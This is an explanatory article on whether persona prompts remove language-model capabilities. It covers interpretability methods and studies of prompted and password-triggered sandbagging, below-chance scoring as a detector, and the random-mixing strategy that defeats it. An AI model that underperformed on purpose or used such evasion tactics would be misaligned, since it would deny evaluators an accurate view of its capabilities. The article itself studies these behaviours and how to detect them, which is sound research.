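# Does Playing an Ignorant or Weaker Character Remove a Language Model's Capability?

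## How a prompt changes an answer without changing the model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often tell them to play a character, such as a tax lawyer, a patient teacher or a child. Researchers call such an instruction a persona prompt. It is part of the input text, and it describes the character whose knowledge, skill and manner the output should match.

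Most persona prompts describe somebody competent, but some describe a novice, a small child or a weaker computer system. A model playing one of these characters often gives worse answers than it gives without a character. Some people hope to contain a dangerous capability by giving the model a character who lacks it. Others test models for dangerous capabilities and worry about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Both groups need to know whether the model never worked out the right answer, or worked it out and then produced something else. The output looks the same in both cases.

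### Weights and runs

Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights. Vicuna-13B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 13 billion of them. Ordinary use does not change the weights, but further training (fine-tuning) does. Each use of the model on one input is called a run, and it produces many temporary values, called internal states. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, these states depend only on the weights and the input.

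The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta whose weights are public, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (126 in the largest Llama 3.1 model). Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets the vector at one position in the text take in information from earlier positions. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and seems to retrieve many of the stored facts.

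Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. After any given layer it equals the token's original vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

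The model converts the last layer's state vector into a prediction. It normalises the vector, which brings its numbers to a standard scale, and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities that add up to one.

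A multiple-choice question on the chemical symbol for potassium might have the options A) P, B) K, C) Po and D) Pt, where B is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring all other tokens, that the scores at some layer are 4 for B, 2 for A and 1 each for C and D. Softmax gives B a probability of about 81%. If a later layer adds 3 to A's score, A rises to 71% and B falls to 26%. The answer changes from B to A even though B's score is still 4. Because each layer adds to the stream, the model can give a wrong answer while the right one is still represented in the vector.

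The model runs once to produce a one-letter answer. For a longer answer, it appends each new token to the input and runs again, so a character's earlier words help shape its later ones.

### Three persona prompts on one question

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, used about the plainest persona prompt there is. They wrote "If you were a {persona}" into the input and filled in the blank, with no further training and no worked examples. For exam questions the blank held an expert, such as a high school computer science expert. For a game of repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs it held a person of a stated age, from two years upwards. They write the probability of an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$ as

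$$p_{\text{LLM}}(t \mid c^{(p)}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_{\text{LLM}}(t_k \mid c^{(p)}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}),$$

where $c^{(p)}$ is the input text with persona $p$ in it. The persona appears only to the right of the bar, as a condition. The function $p_{\text{LLM}}$, which the weights define, is the same for a professor and for a two-year-old.

Now put three different persona prompts in front of the potassium question.

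The prompt "You are an expert in chemistry" describes a character who would answer B, as a competent model would without the prompt. Developers use such prompts hoping for better results. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) gives the usual intuition, which is that the persona helps the model draw on a more relevant part of its stored knowledge. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) summarizes the measured effects on accuracy as small and uneven, and *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are usually positive or not significant.

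The prompt "You are a ten-year-old" describes a character who may well not know the symbol for potassium. The symbol, K, comes from the Latin name *kalium*, and a child who has never seen that name will probably guess P. To imitate that child well, a model needs to estimate what ten-year-olds know and what mistakes they make. But some ten-year-olds know the symbol, and a model playing one of them should answer B.

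"Deliberately answer wrongly" describes a speaker who knows the right answer and fails on purpose. Here A, C and D are equally good outputs, and only B, the correct answer, breaks the instruction. This task therefore depends on the right answer, which the child's task need not do. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, someone who picks letters blindly will get about a quarter of the questions right. To score well below a quarter over many questions, a speaker needs some information about which option is correct in order to avoid it.

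The last two prompts both lower the score, but evidence about a model told to fail does not automatically apply to a model playing someone ignorant. A model that reliably answers wrongly must be sensitive to the truth somewhere in its processing, whereas a model could play the child by producing whatever a child would say, without working through the chemistry.

Where the persona prompt appears in the text also matters, because attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions but never from later ones. The exam template that Salewski and colleagues give puts the question and the four options before the persona. The internal states over the words of the question are therefore identical for every persona, and the persona can have an effect only from its own position onwards. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and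 Jain (2025) put the persona in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before anything the user writes, so it can affect the states at every word of the question. All their characters are students, and a single token separates, say, the good student from the bad one.

### Three instruments for looking inside a run

Researchers can't determine from the output alone how a model produced it, so they examine the model's internal states, mainly with three methods.

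**The logit lens** treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, give the exact recipe. Take the state $h_\ell$ at the final position of the input after layer $\ell$, normalise it as the model would normalise its last state, multiply by the output matrix $W_U$, and apply softmax:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

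Barez and colleagues leave the normalising step out of their formula. For the potassium question, one would read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at each layer and see which is highest. The method needs no training and uses the same matrix that produces the model's actual output. It works best when the answer is a single predictable token, which is one reason experiments so often use multiple-choice questions.

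The weakness of the logit lens is that a middle layer may not store information in a form the output matrix can decode. Some researchers therefore use a "tuned lens", which first passes the state through a small learned translation for each layer. But they train that translation to reproduce the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues caution that its readings can come to resemble that output and obscure the steps in between. This is a problem when looking for a right answer that later layers overturn. The logit lens can show that a middle state already favours a certain token when decoded with the output matrix, but not that later layers use that information. If no such token appears, the information may still be present.

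**A linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal states. For example, one might run the model on a thousand exam questions, save the state at layer 20 each time, and label each saved state with the letter of the correct option. The probe then learns a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

predicts the label, where $g$ turns the scores into a choice. The researcher tests it on questions that it has not seen. A probe can look for things that no single output token expresses, such as whether a sentence is true or whether the model has an instruction to fail. High accuracy establishes that a simple classifier can recover the property from the state; it does not establish that the model makes any use of the property, and the probe may even have learned something that merely tends to accompany it.

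**Activation patching** intervenes where the other two only read. It copies an internal state from one run into another and looks at what changes in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two similar prompts that lead to different outputs.
2. Run the model on the first prompt and save the internal states of interest.
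3. Run the model on the second prompt, overwrite the state at the chosen place with the saved one, and let the run continue.
4. Compare the output with what the second prompt gives when nobody interferes.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Lincroft and colleagues give Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and it predicts "Rome". When they copy in the layer-20 state from the end of "Eiffel Tower" in a parallel sentence, the model predicts "Paris". The logit lens, applied to the same copied state, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, so the lens's top token for a state can differ from the token that state leads the model to predict.

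For a weak character, one would copy a state from the expert's run into the child's. If the output moves from A to B, that state was sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a state from the child's run into the expert's tests whether the state it replaces was necessary. If the answer stays right, it was not. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not equivalent. Suppose that either of two components is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one repairs the output, but damaging one doesn't change it, because the other still works. If the answer needs both components, the results are reversed.

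The choice of layer also affects what a patch can show. A state from a late layer already contains the results of all the layers before it. If copying such a state into the child's run produces B, the patch may only have carried over an answer that the expert's run had already computed. This doesn't show whether the child's run had computed that answer by itself. Experiments therefore need patches at both early and late layers. The scoring method also matters, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and methods can lead to different conclusions.

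If a patch copies internal state from one prompt's run into another's and the output changes, the copied state carried a difference between the two prompts that the output depends on. This doesn't show that the information is only there, or that the same place matters for other prompts. For example, comparing an honest prompt with an order to answer wrongly finds the parts of the model that respond to that order, but different parts may respond to "you are a ten-year-old."

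### What is in doubt

Here, "capability" means what a model can do under some input with its current weights, whether or not it does so in a given run. By this definition, a persona prompt cannot remove a capability, and no experiment is needed to show this, because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If the model answers B when prompted as an expert and A when prompted as a ten-year-old, switching back to the expert prompt produces B again.

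Experiments can determine whether the capability operates in a particular run. For example, a model may answer a question correctly under an ordinary prompt and wrongly in character. (Poonia and Jain similarly choose questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong.) In the run that ends in the wrong answer, the processing that leads to the right one may never start. It may also form the right answer, which later layers then overturn. Or the persona prompt may take effect before any answer has formed, so that a wrong answer forms instead of the right one.

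Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model in a misleading context knows the right answer but gives the wrong one. The contexts they studied were lists of examples with false labels, and the model tended to copy those labels. Playing a child who doesn't know the answer and following an order to fail are different contexts, so the conjecture needs separate tests for each.

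## Four things "the capability is gone" could mean

Someone who sees a model get the potassium question wrong while it plays a ten-year-old might say that the capability is gone. That could describe four different situations:

1. Absent. The weights lack what the model would need, and no input will bring out the right answer.
2. Idle. The weights hold it, but this run doesn't exercise it. Nothing in the run's internal states marks K as the symbol for potassium.
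3. Formed but unused. The run does work out that K is right, and a researcher could read this from the internal states, but the output would have been the same without it.
4. Used. Information about the right answer helps to settle the output. For example, the model picks A because B is right and the prompt asks for a wrong answer.

Only an absent capability is gone in the strict sense.

### An observation for each boundary

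A tester can distinguish an absent capability from an idle one by removing the persona prompt and asking again, without changing the weights. If the model now gets such questions right more often than it would by guessing, the weights held the capability all along. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adding a chosen vector to the internal states during a run) can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. Failing the test doesn't prove that the capability is absent, because developers can train a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password that the tester may not have.

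Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, makes this boundary harder to draw. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses "true forgetting" only for a model that behaves as if its training had never included the material. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. A model could meet Dingeto's standard but not the survey's. Such a model would lack the capability, since no input brings out the answer, but its weights would still hold traces that make relearning easy.

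Distinguishing "idle" from "formed but unused" requires looking inside the run that produced the wrong answer. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and uses a simple linear readout to find which option the model's internal states mark as correct. In eight models prompted to deceive, the readout found the right option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer, it found the right option only 28 to 40% of the time. Without that baseline, the high figures could reflect clues in the wording of the options rather than the models' knowledge.

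After unlearning, the readout fell to the baseline. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that existing unlearning methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the hidden states. Both could be right about different methods. But a failed readout is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the information may survive in a form that readout misses. For the same reason, one unsuccessful probe can't establish that a capability is idle.

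An answer that can be read from a model's internal state may have no effect on its output. To find out whether the model uses the answer, a researcher has to change or remove it and see whether the output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that did this by erasing whatever a probe had found. In that work, how well the probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the task depended on it.

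*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) gives an example, though from one model and only 28 base conversations. A probe could read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect. The same intervention worked from about layer 36. Information that has no effect at the layer where a probe finds it may still affect the answer later, so it is "unused" only if it has no effect anywhere in the run.

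If the model is avoiding the right answer, the effect of an intervention depends on which internal answer it substitutes. Suppose the model says A because B is right. Changing the internal answer from B to C may well leave it saying A, since A is still wrong, but changing the internal answer to A should make it give a different answer.

### Refusal, ordinary error and sandbagging

The four states describe what happens to a model's knowledge during a run, not its motives or the kind of reply it gives, so quite different failures can come from the same state.

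A model that replies "I can't help with that" has visibly refused. It may lack the knowledge, have it but not use it, or form the answer and decline because of what the answer contains. Refusals can also distort a score. A grader who marks 100 refusals as wrong answers records 0 out of 100, which looks like perfect avoidance.

An ordinary error is a wrong answer that nothing in the context called for. Many errors come from missing knowledge, but Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied errors in which the answer was available. Their prompts set one label to "apple" and, after some filler text, another to "banana", then added more filler and asked for the value of the first label. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong value with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on its last layer could still read the right one 74% of the time, compared with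 about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens, the model got 0 of 400 right, and restating the value near the question raised that to 399. No prompt had told the model to fail, so an answer that a probe can read but that doesn't appear in the output is not, by itself, a sign of pretence.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from refusal and error by its dependence on context. A sandbagging model has the capability but strategically suppresses it where a test would reveal it. An instruction or incentive in the input can cause this (prompted sandbagging), or fine-tuning can make good performance depend on a trigger such as a password (trained sandbagging).

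Sandbagging thus rules out an absent capability but is compatible with the other three states. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off a small share of the attention heads (the units that make up each attention layer) in four models prompted to answer wrongly. Accuracy rose, and the same change lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points under honest prompts. This is good evidence that the weights held the capability, but it doesn't show whether the models had already formed the right answer while sandbagging or whether switching off the heads allowed them to form it.

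### The argument from scores below chance

Sometimes the answers alone show that a speaker is using information about what is right. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" to nearly everything, including single-digit sums. Tsuji, who was examining him for the court, laid out two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect picked the less valuable set every time, over more than ten trials. Someone who couldn't tell would get about half right, and would get ten wrong in a row with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The suspect had to be comparing the sums to be wrong so consistently.

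For a test with four options per question, the argument runs as follows:

1. The speaker must choose one of the four options every time. Refusals and "I don't know" don't count as answers.
2. The position of the right option is random, so a habit such as always choosing C gains and loses nothing on average.
3. The wrong options have no special pull on people who don't know the answer.
4. A speaker with no information about the right answers therefore has one chance in four on each question.
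5. This speaker's score is so far below a quarter that bad luck is not a credible explanation.
6. So the speaker's choices depended on information about which options were right.

On 100 questions a guesser averages 25 right, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The probability of 5 or fewer is

$$P(X \le 5) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{100-k} \approx 1.17 \times 10^{-7},$$

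or about 1 in 8.5 million. A score of 15 or fewer is much weaker evidence, since about one guesser in 90 would do as badly.

A score far below chance shows that a model used some information about the options, but not that it worked out the right answer each time. Someone who knows only that Pt is platinum can choose D on the potassium question and be certain it is wrong, without knowing that the answer is K. The data in *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) fit this. On physics questions with ten options, where guessing would give 10%, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 34% under an honest prompt and 3% when the prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct. It therefore avoided the right option on 97% of questions under the second prompt, though it could pick it out on only about a third under the first.

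Some models also score near zero when a prompt tells them to lie. But a general request to do badly may not make a model avoid correct answers at all. Cacioli told three small models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, and tested each on four subjects. None of the twelve scores was significantly below chance. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly answered as before. Llama-3-8B did worse, largely because it favoured certain answer letters.

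Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, then rotated the options to see whether Llama's preference followed the letters or the content. When told to underperform, the model chose E for 51% of questions in the original order and 50% after rotation. It was right 72% of the time when the right answer was E, almost twice its average when answering honestly, and 4% of the time when the right answer was A. An examiner whose test had most of its right answers at A would have seen a score below chance and suspected the model of avoiding right answers, so the argument needs their positions to be random. The content still had some influence, since Llama chose E more often when E was right (72%) than it did overall (50%).

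### Misconceptions, and scores that prove nothing

The premise about the pull of wrong options fails more often than one might expect. Gapminder's *Misconception Study 2017* asked the public in fourteen rich countries twelve three-option questions about the state of the world. Guessing would give 4 right answers on average, but people got 2.2. Gapminder had dropped a thirteenth question because 87% of people got it right, which lowers the average somewhat. Fifteen percent got all twelve wrong, which would happen to a guesser less than 1% of the time. Gapminder attributes this to false beliefs, and it is implausible that millions of people know the truth about global development and are hiding it. The model that scored 0 out of 400 on recalling a label had no secret strategy either. Karim and colleagues attribute errors of this kind largely to the pull of whatever value came last.

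Tsuji partly guarded against this in the coin test by varying which side the more valuable set was on and whether it had more or fewer coins. A false rule such as "more coins means more money" would therefore have produced some right answers. With a language model, an easier check is to ask the same questions under an honest prompt. If the model scores 60% under that prompt and 3% when told to fail, its own misconceptions can't explain the drop.

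Checking for below-chance scores is most informative when the model is told to answer wrongly, and much less helpful when the character is simply ignorant. If the test contains many tempting wrong answers, such as P as the symbol for potassium, a faithful imitation of a ten-year-old will score below chance whether or not the model used the right answers.

A score at chance is even weaker evidence that the capability is gone. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that checking for below-chance scores detects 40 to 60% of people who feign an impairment in laboratory studies. About 45 to 50% deliberately mix right and wrong answers to look as if they are guessing, which requires knowing the right answer on every trial. In their own experiment, 73 people used this strategy to fake red-green colour blindness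 over 100 trials. In the plain version of the test, their totals did not distinguish them from simulated guessers. The order of their answers did so moderately well, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often.

"I don't know" is no better, since an honest novice and a pretender can both say it. Tsuji turned to the coins because the suspect's repeated "I do not know" proved nothing. Tsuji also warns against offering that answer as an option.

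Making the typical mistakes of real pupils also doesn't show whether a model has hidden knowledge. In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026) use the spread of wrong answers to tell guessing from shared misconceptions. In one of their invented examples, 20 pupils answer a five-option question and 4 get it right, as expected from guessing. If the other 16 all choose B, they probably share a misconception, but answers spread evenly over the four wrong options look like guesses. When they checked a standard physics test, most wrong answers on the items with the least spread matched a misconception documented in earlier student interviews. A model that imitates pupils well should show the same clusters whether its own knowledge is absent, idle, unused or used.

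### An actor, a grandmaster and a sum

Suppose an actor who speaks Spanish is playing a tourist who doesn't, and another actor shouts at him in Spanish that the step behind him is loose. He can't help understanding, so his Spanish isn't idle. If the script tells him to look blank, and he would look just as blank at any other Spanish sentence, he understands the line but doesn't use that understanding. If he is improvising and takes care not to glance at the step, he is using it. The director could find out which by changing the Spanish line without warning and watching whether the performance changes with its meaning. Asking him to translate the line afterwards could show that he knows Spanish, but not that he understood the line during the scene, since he might have remembered the sounds and worked out the meaning later. For the same reason, asking a model again without its persona prompt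 doesn't show what happened in the earlier run.

A grandmaster can play like a beginner by following a crude rule, such as taking any piece she can, which leaves her deep calculation idle. Or she can use that calculation to find the best move and then choose a worse one that a beginner would like. Even while following the rule, she will probably notice an undefended queen at a glance, so "chess skill" is too broad to assign a single state. The four states apply to a particular piece of knowledge or skill in a particular run, and one run can contain several of them at once.

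Her losses wouldn't settle the matter either. Someone who moved at random would lose nearly every game to a competent opponent, so she could hardly score below chance. Questions without answer choices have the same problem, because nearly every random reply to "What is 347 times 28?" is wrong.

Suppose someone else is asked the same question and refuses to start. Her ability to multiply is idle. She hasn't worked out the result, 9,716, so an instrument couldn't find it in her head. If the question were 2 plus 2, she could still refuse to answer, but 4 would already have come to mind. It seems that a capability can stay idle more easily when the answer takes work, which makes tasks with many steps a better place to look for idle capabilities in a model than one-word facts.

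### The claim that a model cannot "unknow"

Developers of educational software use language models as simulated students, for instance so that new teachers can practise. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that models, unlike human learners, "cannot genuinely 'unknow' solution schemas or expert heuristics once internalized". They add that even when a model is prompted to act like a novice, expert knowledge that the student doesn't have still influences its hidden reasoning. They call this problem the competence paradox.

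Read as a claim about weights, this means that a prompt can't remove knowledge, which is certainly right. Human experts can't forget on request either, so the contrast with human learners seems overdrawn. Further training, however, can remove knowledge. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated novices created by using unlearning to remove chosen programming concepts. Their ignorance was more stable than that of characters made by prompting alone, though they could regain the concepts through more training or through dialogue with a coach.

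The remark about hidden reasoning goes further, because if expert knowledge shapes the reasoning in every run, the knowledge is never idle. This is an empirical claim, but Yuan and colleagues' paper is theoretical and includes no experiment to test it. The claim may well be true of knowledge that works like the actor's Spanish but not of knowledge that works like long multiplication. Even if it is true, it doesn't show whether a right answer, once formed, affects the output.

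Their standards for a good simulated student don't depend on the claim. The simulator must apply a given misconception consistently, make mistakes that follow from a stated list of what the student can and can't access, and perform at the student's level elsewhere. These standards all concern what the simulated student says and does, so a simulator could in principle meet them in any of the four states.

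*StudentSim* (2026) describes a more testable version of the paradox, in which the model's trained habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the description of a weak student. If so, transcripts should contain leaks, where the character uses knowledge or skill it should lack. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) looked for leaks in 3,339 utterances by simulated young learners in 130 conversations with human teachers. A leak shows that the knowledge was neither absent nor idle when the model produced those words, but a transcript without leaks is compatible with all four states.

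## How well models play characters who know less or can do less

Leaks of knowledge that a character shouldn't have are easiest to measure when that knowledge is a fact in the prompt. A researcher can put a secret in the prompt, state that the character doesn't know it, then change the secret and see whether the character's words change too. Leaks of facts stored in the model's weights are harder to measure because those facts are harder to change. Skills such as reading or subtraction are even harder to test, because a child who reads badly still gets many answers right, and a model playing that child should too.

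### Facts the model can read and the character can't

Many games and simulations record who is present in each scene, who can hear whom, and which languages each character knows. The software passes this record to a language model that speaks for one character at a time, so the model receives information that its character couldn't perceive. Zhang (2026) wrote 480 such scenes for *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* to test whether the extra information appears in the character's lines. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays a bystander who knows no Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said.

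Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, which consists of an object and a place. Zhang scores a reply as

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil}),$$

where $I(\text{target})$ is 1 if the reply names the object or the place from its own scene and 0 if it names neither, and $I(\text{foil})$ does the same for the object and place in the twin. Suppose the bystander has learned nothing and always guesses the basement. In the version with the mirror in the basement, the guess scores 1. In the twin it scores −1, so the average over the pair is 0. The average rises above 0 only if replies tend to change when the hidden fact changes. The director could test the Spanish-speaking actor in the same way.

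Zhang tested 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with up to 40 billion parameters. $D$ averaged 66.7 percentage points when the speech was in a language missing from the character's list, and 72.2 points when the speech was in English but the record marked it as inaudible. No model scored below 45 in either condition. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, the models named the hidden fact in 0.3% of replies.

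The models leaked the secret even when the companion didn't ask for it. $D$ was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said and 50.1 when the companion only asked what to do next. In a second set of scenes with new characters, the same models leaked private messages (72.0 points) and actions that the character couldn't see (60.6). Some characters also acted on what they shouldn't have known. When characters played by four of the models had to choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object from place B to place A raised the share who chose A by 49 to 63 points.

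One possible explanation is that the models misread the record and inferred that the character could hear or understand the speech. To check this, Zhang asked the models, out of character, what the character could perceive. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes answered correctly, $D$ was 68.4, slightly higher than overall. Misreading explains more of the result for inaudible speech, where two models, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, were right only 34% and 54% of the time. Sometimes a single reply both respected the limit and broke it, as when one character claimed not to understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

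A bare list of languages might also be too subtle a hint. Adding a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language lowered $D$ by 32.7 points, so clearer wording helps a good deal, but six of the models still scored between 39 and 69.

### Models that keep the secret

Most of the proprietary models that Zhang tested did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 never exceeded 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never exceeded 9. When the character could hear and understand the speech, these models used it in about 99% of their replies, so they weren't simply making every character vague.

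Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, with 26.0 points when the record only listed the character's languages. Its score fell to 3.0 when Zhang let it reason more before answering. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked about as much as the small ones. Within two model families, leaks grew with size. Qwen3.5's leak rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion, though the smallest models may simply make less use of anything in a scene.

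Whether a model kept to what its character knew could also depend on prompt details unrelated to that knowledge. Gemma-4-31B's leakage of inaudible speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, replacing the description of the character had the largest effect, raising $D$ from 9 to 68. Changing four features of the prompt together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A score near zero in one format is therefore weak evidence about another format, at least for models that haven't been tested this way.

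Zhang suggests that the leaks come from the models' training data. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things that a character fails to notice, so a model may continue the scene from the position of someone who sees all of it. As support, Zhang reports that when the open-weight models were asked to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much (76 and 81 points) as when they played the character (82 and 87). But a competent human author would also keep the secret out of that line, so the similar scores show that the models fail at both tasks. The scores fit Zhang's explanation but give little reason to prefer it over others.

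Letting the open-weight models write out their reasoning first mostly didn't help. Across seven of them, leaks of foreign speech stayed the same. Leaks of inaudible speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18.

Zhang stopped the leak by changing what the model reads. A program replaced every event in the record that the character couldn't perceive with whatever the character could still observe, for example that Alex seems to be putting something away. Averaged over four kinds of hidden event, $D$ fell from 60.7 points to 0, as it had to, because a model can't repeat a sentence it never received. It is more informative that the characters still used what they were allowed to know about as often as before (the change was 0.6 points). When the program deleted the whole event instead, characters mentioned the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared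 with 100%.

The method needs a correct record of what each character can perceive. Without one, the model can first list what the character perceives and then answer from that list. This reduced leaks by 65% on average, but some models copied the secret into the list, as GLM-4.7-Flash did in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. A model that does its own filtering can also remove too much. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one event to Casey saying something in Japanese even when the character understood Japanese, and its use of permitted content fell from 86% to 0%.

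### Pretending not to know what happened later

A program can keep a fact out of the model's input, but it can't remove one the model learned in training. Whether a character seems not to know such a fact depends on how the model responds to the prompt. Researchers have studied this mostly with dates, by telling a model to answer as if its training data had ended years earlier.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B could answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. Some questions were about facts. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff in 2022 should name Joe Biden as the US president. Others were about the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, a model should take "TikTok" to mean the sound of a clock. A third set asked about events that a later event had changed. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should expect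 the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody then knew that a pandemic would delay them until 2021. The models succeeded on about 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the questions about changed events.

The two high figures reflect real success at producing older answers, but the scoring was generous. The factual questions offered two options, one fitting the real cutoff and one fitting the pretended cutoff, and a model succeeded if it switched. It could do this by recognising which option was older, which requires knowing both. For words, the definition given with the prompt only had to be relatively closer to the old meaning than the one given without it.

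The Olympics question is harder because, to answer 2020, the model has to notice that the date it remembers depends on the pandemic, and then undo that effect. A model that answers 2021 may be unable to set its knowledge aside, or it may not have noticed the connection. Not noticing probably explains many of the failures, because models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72% of these questions, depending on the wording of the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 managed 13 to 15%. If R1 reached 2020 by reasoning that the pandemic hadn't happened yet, it used its knowledge of the pandemic to play a character who lacked that knowledge.

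Forecasting gives a more sensitive test, because a little knowledge of the outcome can shift a model's probability without appearing in its text. Researchers would like to test models' forecasting on past events, since waiting for future ones can take years. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether having models pretend to have an earlier knowledge cutoff makes this possible. They took 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Of these, 201 were settled before the earliest training cutoff among the nine models tested, so the models had probably seen the outcomes, and 276 were settled after the latest cutoff. They instructed every model to use only what it could have known before 1 January 2023.

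They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

$$B = (p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% for something that happened scores 0.01, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If the pretence worked, the models would score about equally well on both groups of questions.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the events they had probably read about. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions, which comes close to a convincing imitation of ignorance, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

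The later questions might also have been harder for everyone. The researchers checked this with questions from the last three months of 2024, which by their count fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that were new to both, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so its advantage in late 2024 probably came from knowing outcomes. This is good evidence, but it comes from one pair of models, and the comparison can't change only one fact, as Zhang's twin scenes do.

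Li, Wang and colleagues also checked the models' written reasoning for references to events after the pretended cutoff. In the models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning contained none, yet these models had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the others (0.067). The researchers take this as a sign that such models are worse at suppressing what they know. But they may also know more outcomes and so have more to suppress, and the gap alone can't distinguish these explanations.

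### Pupils who read too well

To play a pupil, a model has to act as if it lacks a skill, and its answers can be compared with those of real children. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used nearly 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to questions about short texts. The pupils got 69% right in one half of the data and 66% in the other. Balog and Bakken told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and that the pupil might not always be right. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference for the two models they tried it on.

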